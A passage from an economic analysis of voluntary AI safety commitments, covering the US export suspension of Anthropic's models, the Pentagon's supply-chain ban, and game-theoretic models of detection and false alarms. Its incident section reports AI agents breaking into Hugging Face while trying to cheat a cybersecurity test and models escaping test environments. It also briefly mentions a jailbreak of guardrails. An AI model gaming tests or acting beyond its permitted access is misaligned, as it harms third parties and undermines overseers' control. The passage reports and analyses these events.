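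Developers' decisions about the Code are some evidence of how much they value easier treatment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Easier treatment evidently wasn't enough to persuade Meta, though the Code's copyright rules may have deterred it as much as the safety measures did.

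### Permits, power and land

Data centres are a more promising source of leverage because developers can't train or run models without them. If a developer has spent $10 billion on a site that then waits six months for a power connection, the delay costs it about $500 million at a 10 per cent cost of capital, and it has to do without the computing power in the meantime.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. He didn't make this help depend on how safely a developer behaves. A government could do so, since President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal sites for AI data centres had attached security conditions, including measures to protect the models, though Trump revoked that order.

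Control over data centres is divided among federal agencies, which handle federal land and some environmental reviews, and states, counties and utilities, which decide much of the rest. Many sites belong to cloud companies that rent computing power to several developers, so an agency that delayed a permit to punish one developer would hurt the others too.

A permit is also a single large favour that a regulator can't easily take back once the data centre is running. The threat of withholding one then works only on a developer that plans to build more sites. A developer could also wait until it had its permit before breaking a promise.

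### The federal review scheme

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days.

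The order gives developers little in return. It promises to keep their information confidential and protect their intellectual property, but they would not need that protection if they did not share their models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that developers may cooperate more closely with security agencies but also face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. Early access mainly benefits the trusted partners. A developer can choose its own partners without the government's help, as Anthropic did when it first released its Mythos model to a small group.

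The scheme could also be expensive. Thirty days is more than 40 per cent of the average gap between OpenAI's major releases, although a developer can run its own tests during that period. Based on the order's text alone, b could easily be smaller than c. Any benefit can also end suddenly, because the order creates no right or benefit enforceable against the government.

It is also unclear what a developer would have to do to keep its place. The order calls for access to models but doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds a danger or a developer declines to take part. The detailed framework may answer these questions. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration hadn't published it by 13 October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The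 Many Open Questions*. The unknowns he listed included which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether a developer in the scheme may still share models with foreign governments.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government's most valuable form of support may be permission to sell models to foreigners, which developers had taken for granted. Until June 2026, the administration had mostly encouraged these sales. An executive order of July 2025 set up a national effort to promote exports of complete American AI systems (*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*, reproduced by George Mason University, 2025).

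On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on model reviews, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5 was a similar model for the general public with guardrails to prevent misuse. The letter required Anthropic to get US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The requirement covered some Anthropic employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers.

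The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of such powers on an AI model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's guardrails. A trusted partner had told the government about it, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said it had spent thousands of hours testing the guardrails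 with outside groups, including the US government, before launch.

The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address the models' security risks and agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. The government thus obtained new voluntary commitments by lifting restrictions it had just imposed.

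Anthropic earns $65 billion a year, or about $3.2 billion in 18 days, but it lost only part of that during the suspension because its other models stayed on sale. If the two suspended models would have brought in a fifth of its revenue, the suspension cost it about $640 million, more than three times the ceiling of its defence contract. The true share isn't public, and some customers presumably switched to Anthropic's older models. The company had also filed for a stock market listing less than two weeks before the letter arrived, which made it a bad time to look unreliable to investors. A permanent ban on a developer's best models would cost far more than the $1.1 billion a year at the top of the yardstick.

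On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, because the administration had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the announcement with "Bad news", and OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

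### Voluntary scheme or licence in all but name?

These events started a dispute over whether American developers now need the government's permission to release a powerful model.

The executive order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. An analysis in the National Law Review reads this as an explicit prohibition and as a sign that the administration would rather collaborate with developers than burden them. The legal site Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a compulsory scheme without a statute. The order invokes none, and courts would quickly stop an attempt to require permits without one. Even after the Fable suspension, the Congressional Research Service described the scheme as voluntary and warned that it would have gaps if major developers chose to stay out.

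The opposing case rests on what officials have done. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. The government suspended one company's models, a rival then limited its own release on request, and officials later told that rival it could go ahead. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Even before the suspension, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq suggested that taking part might be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, thought the ban might preview how the order would work.

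Concern about this power extends beyond the left. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. In *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the risk intelligence firm RANE worries more that restrictions on releases and exports will slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

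The order doesn't compel anyone to take part. But the government used export law to compel compliance in June, so it may be able to block a model even though no statute backs the order. It's unclear whether export law reaches that far. Ghaffary and Eastland noted that the letter to Anthropic raised legal doubts about using export controls to regulate access to a model. Anthropic complied at once instead of challenging the letter's legality.

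In practice, a developer that received a request like OpenAI's would have been reckless to treat it as optional. This still falls short of a licensing system. The evidence comes from two companies in less than a month, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether every covered model now needs approval.

If the government does control releases, b is close to the full value of selling a new model and clearly exceeds c. The developer's promise is then barely voluntary. Even a large penalty supports safety commitments only if it depends on whether developers keep them. The complaint against Anthropic was about a weakness in its guardrails, not a broken promise, and the company lost access to its market after letting the government test the model. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the approval process was "almost vibes-based," as quoted by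 PYMNTS. Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

In the basic model, suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of losing permission at each release even if it keeps its commitment, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. With δ at 0.95, β falls to 0.76 and q is only 0.125. Support must then be worth about 3.5 times what the commitment costs, compared with 1.2 times in the calculation at the start of this section. Permission to sell a leading model could well be worth that much, but no contract or legal benefit described here is worth nearly as much. If breaking the commitment doesn't raise the risk of losing permission, even the most valuable support gives the developer no reason to keep the commitment.

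Unclear rules also affect which safety measures a developer takes. After June, a sensible developer would focus on the jailbreaks and cyber abilities that officials had shown they cared about, even if it had promised equally careful tests for biological weapons. Anthropic proposed letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that courts can review. Either reform would make the penalty easier to predict but would replace part of the voluntary bargain with a legal duty.

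## Would a government carry out its threat?

In the basic model, q covers both the chance that the regulator notices a breach and the chance that it then acts. But the regulator chooses whether to act, and if it needs the developer, it may prefer to ignore the breach. The government may also accept the safety measures and then withhold its support. A developer that expects either of these has much less reason to keep its commitments.

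### Both sides can gain by cheating

Economists have studied the same problem between employers and workers. In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) considered an employer who promises bonuses that no court would enforce. After a good year the employer would like to keep the money, and after a bad one the worker may prefer quitting to a pay cut. Levin showed that the gap between the highest and lowest discretionary payment can't exceed the discounted value of what the two gain by staying together. The future value of the relationship must therefore be at least as large as the combined amount the two sides could gain by breaking the agreement.

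How they share those gains doesn't matter in this model, because the employer can adjust the fixed salary until neither wants to leave. Suppose a government paid a developer in cash for a safety measure that costs 10 and is worth 20 to the public. Together they gain 10 per release, and with β = 0.9 their future gains are worth 90 today. If the payment is 15, each side's future gains are worth 45, which is more than the 10 the developer would save by skipping the measure or the 15 the government would save by not paying. If the payment is only 11, the total is still 90, but the developer cheats because its future gains are worth 9, less than the 10 it would save.

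The government could fix this by paying more if its support were money, but officials can't easily make small increases in the value of a permit or a place in a testing scheme. Without such adjustments, each side's own share of the future benefits has to exceed what it could gain by breaking the agreement.

Each side may also misjudge how much the other needs it. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a principal, the party that pays, who keeps her alternatives to the relationship secret. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to make those alternatives look worse than they are, get the other party to work hard to preserve the relationship, and then refuse to pay. She exaggerates her alternatives if the other party has the power, because that gets her better terms. So a developer should be sceptical both when officials say they can't do without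 it and when they say they easily could.

### Forgiving a developer the government needs

Suppose the government gains w per release from dealing with a developer that breaks its commitments, and w + v from one that keeps them. The value of the safety measures is v, and w is everything else the government gets from the relationship, such as useful military software, less the cost of the support. The government gets nothing during a suspension.

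The regulator has now caught the developer breaking its promise. If it forgives the breach, the developer concludes that the threat was empty and never complies again, so the government gets w at every release. If it suspends support for T releases, it gets nothing during that time and w + v at every release afterwards. A series of gains that starts T releases later is worth β^T as much today, so the government prefers to carry out the suspension only if

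β^T(w + v) ≥ w

With β = 0.9 and T = 3, the government would carry out its threat only if w is at most about 2.7 times v. For example, if it values the safety measures (v) at 10, it would forgive the developer when the rest of the relationship (w) is worth more than about 27. It would never withdraw support permanently if w is positive, because it would lose w forever and get nothing in return.

The next table compares these limits with the detection rates needed for the developer's side of the bargain, again with b = 15 and c = 10. The penance in the first row is the tit-for-tat penalty, in which the developer keeps its promise once without support.

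| Penalty | Share of breaches the regulator must catch | Largest w at which the government would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| One release of penance | 74% | 10v |
| Three-release suspension | 82% | 2.7v |
| Six-release suspension | 47% | 1.1v |
| 21-release suspension | 25% | 0.12v |
| Permanent withdrawal | 22% | None above zero |

A regulator that misses most breaches has to threaten a long suspension to deter them, but a government that values the developer won't carry out that threat. The penance is a much more credible threat because the government still gets the safety measures during the penance.

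These figures assume that the government is as patient as the developer. If the government's β is 0.8, perhaps because an election is near, it would carry out a three-release suspension only if w is at most about 1.05v.

A long penalty is more credible if the government has a good substitute for the developer's model or if other developers are watching. The size of w depends on how much better the developer's model is than the next one the government could buy, so w may be small even for an excellent model if a rival sells one nearly as good. As for other developers, suppose that five more are watching, that each one's compliance is worth v, and that all of them would stop complying if the government forgave the first. By forgiving, the government would then lose another 5v per release, so even permanent withdrawal is credible if w is no more than 5v.

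The government and the developer may also negotiate an early end to a suspension, since the developer wants its support back and the government wants its supplier back. If the developer expects this, a six-release suspension deters it no more than a one-release suspension would. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) describes a framework that allows for different assumptions about how actively the parties renegotiate.

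The official who has to sign a suspension order may prefer to shirk, like the regulators in *Trust AI Regulation?*, by Alalawi and colleagues. Suspending a popular supplier will probably bring the official complaints from its users and little credit for any accident the suspension prevents.

### Taking the safety measures and keeping the support

The government's other temptation is one that regulators of electricity and telephone companies also face. Once a utility has built a power station, the regulator can cut prices until they barely cover fuel and wages. The utility will keep the station running, since it can't get its money back by closing it, but it won't build another. A utility that expects such cuts won't build a station in the first place.

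*Trigger Price Regulation* (Salant and Woroch, 1992) shows that repeated dealings between a utility and its regulator can solve the problem. The utility invests only as long as the regulator allows a fair price, so a regulator that cares about future supply has a reason to be fair. *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1994) compares legal systems in a similar repeated game and finds that a legal right to a fair return on useful investments can sustain efficient investment in more circumstances than a system that leaves prices to the regulator.

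A developer that has delayed a launch and handed over its test results is in the utility's position, because the government could now refuse the contract it promised. Refusing would usually be short-sighted. If the support costs the government 15 and the safety measure is worth 10 to it at every later release, refusing saves 15 once but loses future benefits worth 90 today.

The temptation is greater if the government can use support to extract more concessions. Officials give up almost nothing by permitting a model's sale, so they can threaten to withhold permission each time they want another concession. In June 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after the company made new commitments. But each new demand raises c and reduces the value of continued cooperation, which is the developer's reason to keep its word. With b = 15 and perfect detection, the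 developer keeps its word only if c is at most 13.5, so it would agree to a demand of 14 intending to break its promise. If the regulator catches half of breaches, the limit is about 12.3.

A legal right might protect a developer as it protects a utility. For example, a law could require support to continue unless the regulator shows that the developer broke a stated commitment. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how much protection American law currently gives a developer.

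### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The dispute began over how the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, could use Anthropic's models. The company insisted on limited restrictions in the contract and spoke publicly about its concerns, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It publicly refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

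On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring its products from the department's supply chain (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the results.

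| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
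| Result | Permanent injunction against the ban | Ban upheld, two votes to one |

The Washington court thought Anthropic could be a risk without being hostile. Steptoe notes that the court relied on evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the company had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that lives would be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

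On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The company says the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review) advises contractors to treat the ban as in force.

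The government was clearly willing to carry out a severe threat against Anthropic, a leading developer. This fits the condition above, because the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI lowered w. Even so, the Pentagon gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months after the decision, to end all its Anthropic-related activities.

But Anthropic lost this support because it kept its own restrictions, which reverses the incentive in the basic model. Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of losing its contracts if it keeps a restriction and a 10 per cent chance if it drops the restriction. Dropping the restriction then saves the developer c and makes it more likely to keep its contracts. More generous support strengthens the incentive to drop the restriction, since the developer has more to lose by keeping it.

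Limits on military use are different from the promises to test models that this bargain is meant to protect, so a government could punish a developer over the limits and still reward it for the promises. There is little sign that the administration did so with Anthropic. The company signed the White House Accord four days after it lost in Washington, and seven weeks later the administration was still defending the ban.

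The rulings also suggest that a developer has limited legal protection when the government changes its terms. The California court protected Anthropic, but the government needed only one of its two designations to survive. According to Mondaq, the Washington court accepted that the department had skipped required procedures before the ban, but called this a harmless error. National Law Review warns that officials might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans.

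### When the threat is a law

Threatening a law avoids the problem that the government may need the developer's models. The government loses something when it drops a developer, but if it passes a good law, it gets the safety measures and can still buy the models. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen 1997) treats a threat as credible only if the government would take the same action in its own interest without an agreement. By this standard, the threat of a law is credible when the government wants the law, but not when it comes from a president who opposes it.

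Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled how the threat of a law affects voluntary agreements with polluters. With a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how much the firm cleans up depends on how likely the law is. Suppose a law would cost an AI developer 30 per release and has a one-in-three chance of passing. The developer would accept a commitment that costs up to 10 per release to avoid it. If the chance falls to one in ten, it would accept only 3. With several firms, each may leave the effort to the others, which makes an agreement less likely.

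The chance of a law also depends on what firms do. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, started from the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money. Firms can prevent a campaign by doing just enough that the rest isn't worth fighting for. Suppose a law would be worth 12 to campaigners and the campaign would cost them 4. If developers voluntarily adopt measures worth 9, the law would add only 3, so campaigning would no longer be worthwhile. The public gets three-quarters of the benefit without a political fight, but developers can weaken the measures later if they think the campaigners would struggle to organise again.

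Glachant put the lobbying inside the model. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, had a green lobby and a polluters' lobby compete over whether a law passes. An agreement that improved welfare always emerged, and it was more efficient than the law. That result is less encouraging if the polluter is free to break its word. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumed that the regulator's only answer to a breach is to ask the legislature for a law, which arrives in a later period. The polluter then complies only if

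C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x]

C(B) is the cost of the voluntary clean-up, C(L) is the cost of what the law would require, and x is what the polluter would pay in campaign contributions to weaken that law.

Suppose the ideal clean-up is 100 tons, costs rise with the square of the amount, and the key legislator gives equal weight to campaign contributions and public welfare. Glachant's formulas then imply that lobbying cuts the law's requirement to 50 tons and that the polluter spends as much on contributions as on the clean-up. To avoid paying for both, the polluter would voluntarily clean up 71 tons if the law would otherwise take effect immediately. If the law would come later, and the polluter gives that period a weight of 0.9 relative to the present, it would clean up 67 tons. At a weight of 0.5 it would clean up 50 tons, the same as under the law, and at a lower weight it would clean up less.

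Lobbying therefore makes the law a worse alternative, which favours an agreement, but it also makes the law a milder punishment, which makes the agreement harder to enforce. Glachant finds that when the regulator doesn't know how patient the polluter is, agreements do better than laws if the legislature resists lobbying and the polluter is patient, or if the legislature yields easily and the polluter is impatient. In his model, a non-binding agreement never reaches the ideal level. He also points out that a polluter may sign an agreement it doesn't intend to keep, just to postpone the law.

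AI developers benefit when a penalty is delayed because they release models so often. If a breach leads to a law two years later, a developer working at OpenAI's pace has about ten releases in the meantime. If it gives each release 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the burden of the law counts for only 35 per cent as much as it would today. Delay does much less to reduce the weight of losing a contract, because an agency can suspend one in days.

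A government that passes the law it threatened also has to find a new threat. Developers do not all fear the same law, either. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* notes that Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53 before it passed. The prospect of that law therefore gave the company little extra reason to keep its promises.

That law also illustrates Glachant's point about lobbying. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, legislators removed some of its safety and liability provisions after pressure from technology companies. A developer that expects lobbying to weaken the next bill too has less reason to fear it.

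If legislators responded to a developer's broken promise by regulating only the companies that use its model, such as hospitals and banks, the law could benefit the developer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* distinguishes the developer of a general model from specialist companies that adapt it, for example for medicine. If a weak safety minimum applies only to the specialists, the developer can invest less in safety, knowing that they will have to make up the difference. In one numerical example with three specialists, such a minimum made two of their products less safe than they would have been with no rule. Such a minimum also often leaves the developer better off, because it can take more of the specialists' profit.

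Hansen worried more broadly that, when agreements bypass the legislature, the executive and an industry will sign one that suits them both but may leave the public worse off than a law would. Hansen found that giving the legislature an effective veto makes such agreements less likely but doesn't rule them out. This worry applies fairly well to the Accord, which the president and six companies signed without Congress.

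### Enforcers outside the bargain

Watson points out that most contracts rely partly on outside enforcement and partly on the parties' interest in continuing. Voluntary AI commitments can work the same way, because other laws may apply once a developer has published its promise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A company's claim is generally deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release when they don't, it has made a false claim about its product, even though no law required the tests. The Cato Institute argues that publishing the Accord's commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. It also complains that the document sets no limits on the sanctions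 officials might use.

The FTC is already investigating the companies, but the investigation can't have been a response to a breach of the Accord. The agency started its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. News of it broke on 30 September 2026, a day after the Accord was signed (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

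In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing Axios, reported that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and some marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies said with what they did, but it has announced no findings. Engadget also reported that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

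Deception law is an incomplete way to enforce safety commitments. It covers claims made to the public, so a private agreement to give a government institute early access may fall outside it. For a first offence, the FTC can usually get only an order, with fines if the company disobeys it. Vague claims are also hard to prove false, so a company that promises "robust" controls faces less legal risk than one that promises thirty days of outside testing, and a company that promises nothing faces the least risk.

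California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, deals with the last of these problems by making developers publish commitments. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that make the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Every year, they must publish a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an accident that kills or seriously injures dozens of people. They must also publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

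Under California's law, a developer decides most of what goes into its safety framework but can face a financial penalty for not following the framework, as La Nación explains. This turns the company's voluntary promise into a legal duty. The state's attorney general enforces the law and doesn't depend on the developer for military software, so w is close to zero for the official who has to act. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

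However, the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in every eight minutes. The three-week delay priced earlier would cost such a company about $190 million in sales, so the fine alone would not persuade it to wait. A developer can also legally lower its own standard before a difficult release by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

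## How would anyone know that a commitment was broken?

Officials can punish a breach only if someone notices it. In the running example, with b = 15, c = 10 and β = 0.9, even a threat to withdraw support permanently works only if the regulator catches at least 22 per cent of breaches. Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI developers, but there are several reasons to think it is low.

The Accord's vague wording is part of the problem. Even a regulator with complete records couldn't tell whether a company had done enough of the monitoring the Accord calls for.

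The company also holds most of the records. If a developer promises four weeks of tests and stops after two, the evidence is in its own logs and messages and its staff's memories. Customers can't tell from the model, which is the same either way. Published reports are of limited help because the developer writes them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, report outside testers' findings where "possible and relevant". A reader who sees no mention of a problem can't tell whether the testers found none or OpenAI left it out.

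Most breaches also do no visible harm. Suppose that a skipped test would have found a dangerous flaw in one model out of 50, and that people exploit half of such flaws. A regulator that waited for harm would then catch only 1 per cent of breaches, even if it could trace every case of harm back to the skipped test.

An accident does not prove that the tests were poor. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything outside the test's specific settings. A developer might therefore run every test it promised and still release a model that misbehaves.

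### Late news from the developers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company didn't work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

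Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, starting in April. An official who relied on that disclosure would have learned of the earliest case at least three months late, which is enough time for a developer working at OpenAI's pace to release another major model.

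More admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, which should bring such news out sooner, but developers can report only the incidents they notice.

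It can also be hard to tell who was at fault. OpenAI disclosed in August that models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. Irregular, an outside testing company, was running the tests, and the cause was a misconfigured test environment. An official who knew only that a model had reached the internet couldn't tell whether the developer or the tester had been careless. Such evidence doesn't meet the condition that Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin set.

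None of these incidents is in itself a broken commitment. A regulator that treated every incident as a breach would catch more violators, but it would also punish developers that had kept their commitments.

### Adding false alarms to the model

Suppose that a developer that keeps its promise still loses support with probability f at each release, because the regulator mistakes an accident or a misunderstanding for a breach. The value of the bargain is then

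V = (b − c) + β(1 − f)V

which gives

V = (b − c)/(1 − β(1 − f))

A developer that breaks its promise gets b + β(1 − q)V, as before. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

β(q − f)V ≥ c

False alarms weaken the threat in two ways. They make the bargain less valuable, so the developer has less to lose, and they reduce how much cheating adds to its risk of losing support. If the regulator catches half of breaches and never raises a false alarm, a developer that cheats loses 22.5 in expected future support and saves 10. With false alarms at 5 per cent of releases, the expected loss falls to about 14, and the bargain still holds. At 10 per cent the loss is about 9.5, which is less than the saving, so the developer cheats.

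| False alarms per release (f) | Value of the bargain (V) | Share of breaches the regulator must catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 22% |
| 5% | 34.5 | 37% |
| 10% | 26.3 | 52% |
| 20% | 17.9 | 82% |

In this example, the regulator must catch another three percentage points of breaches for each extra percentage point of false alarms. This favours a demanding standard of proof. Suppose a regulator that acts on suspicion alone catches 70 per cent of breaches but wrongly punishes honest developers at 20 per cent of releases. Its threat fails because it would need to catch 82 per cent. A regulator that insists on solid evidence might catch only 40 per cent of breaches, but with false alarms at 2 per cent it needs to catch only 28 per cent, so its threat works.

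A developer can reduce the risk of a false alarm by keeping better records or running more tests than it promised. This extra work may benefit the public, but it also raises c.

### Punishing a developer that is probably innocent

Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models false alarms in a cartel whose firms have agreed to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce, so it can't tell whether a low price means that someone cheated or that demand fell. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, they will all produce freely for a fixed period and then return to limiting output.

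If that penalty is long enough, nobody cheats. Every price war then follows a fall in demand, and the firms know this when they start one. They have to go through with it anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they let low prices go unpunished.

A regulator whose threat works is in the same position. If every developer keeps its promises, every developer the regulator suspends is innocent. But if the regulator excused developers for that reason, it would never suspend anyone, and developers would stop keeping their promises. The suspensions would be hard for officials to defend in public, and even harder to defend in court.

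False alarms also hurt honest developers. Suppose the government detects half of all violations (q = 0.5) and wrongly finds a violation in 5% of honest releases (f = 0.05). If it withdrew support permanently, an honest developer would lose that support after 20 releases on average, or about four years at OpenAI's pace. A temporary suspension would have to last ten releases to deter cheating, compared with six without false alarms. An honest developer would then spend a third of its releases under suspension, when it has no reason to keep up the safety measures.

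### When frequent releases make cooperation harder

In the basic model, more frequent releases raise β, which makes cooperation easier, because the next release comes sooner. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991) that faster play can make cooperation harder when the players see each other's conduct imperfectly. A lower interest rate, more frequent moves and quicker reports are equivalent when everyone sees everything, but the paper separates their effects when they don't. A lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier. When the interest rate is already low, more frequent moves and quicker reports make it harder, because each judgment about a player's conduct then rests on less evidence.

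Suppose outsiders find a serious flaw in 20 per cent of properly tested models and 50 per cent of badly tested ones. If a regulator withdraws support whenever they find one, q is 0.5 and f is 0.2. With b = 15 and c = 10, the threat can work only if q is at least three times f, however patient the developer is. Here q is only 2.5 times f, so the threat fails.

Now suppose the regulator waits for five releases and withdraws support only if at least three of the models had flaws. It still catches half of the developers that skipped the tests on all five, but it wrongly punishes only 6 per cent of honest ones. A very patient developer, with β = 0.99, would now keep its promise.

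With β = 0.9, however, the review comes too late to deter the developer. Skipping the tests at all five releases would save it about 41 in present value, at an expected cost of only about 12 in lost support.

This result is awkward for AI, where five releases take nearly a year. Leaks, incidents and outside researchers' findings come in over months, so a regulator that decides before the next release has only about ten weeks of evidence. If it waits a year, the developer may no longer care much. The regulator would do better to get more evidence about each release.

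The kind of evidence matters too. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that when players can change their actions very often, cooperation can survive if cheating makes rare bad events more likely, but not if honest conduct only makes rare good events more likely, because even an honest partner will often go a short time without good news. A regulator that has to decide quickly should therefore look for signs of trouble, such as models escaping from tests, and read little into the absence of a safety breakthrough.

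### Inspecting past offenders more often

Few regulators can inspect every release thoroughly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a similar problem with factories. It rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms often comply, according to *Regulatory Dealing*. Winston Harrington's explanation, in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), is that the agency divides firms into two groups and inspects one of them more often. A firm caught breaking the rules goes into the closely watched group and has to comply to get out.

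Suppose compliance costs a factory 10 a year and the largest possible fine is 5. If the agency treated all factories alike, none would comply, even if it inspected them every year. Now suppose the agency splits them into two groups, and each year inspects 20 per cent of ordinary factories and 80 per cent of watched ones. An ordinary factory caught in a violation pays nothing but moves to the watched group. A watched factory pays 5 if an inspector finds a violation and returns to the ordinary group if the inspector finds none.

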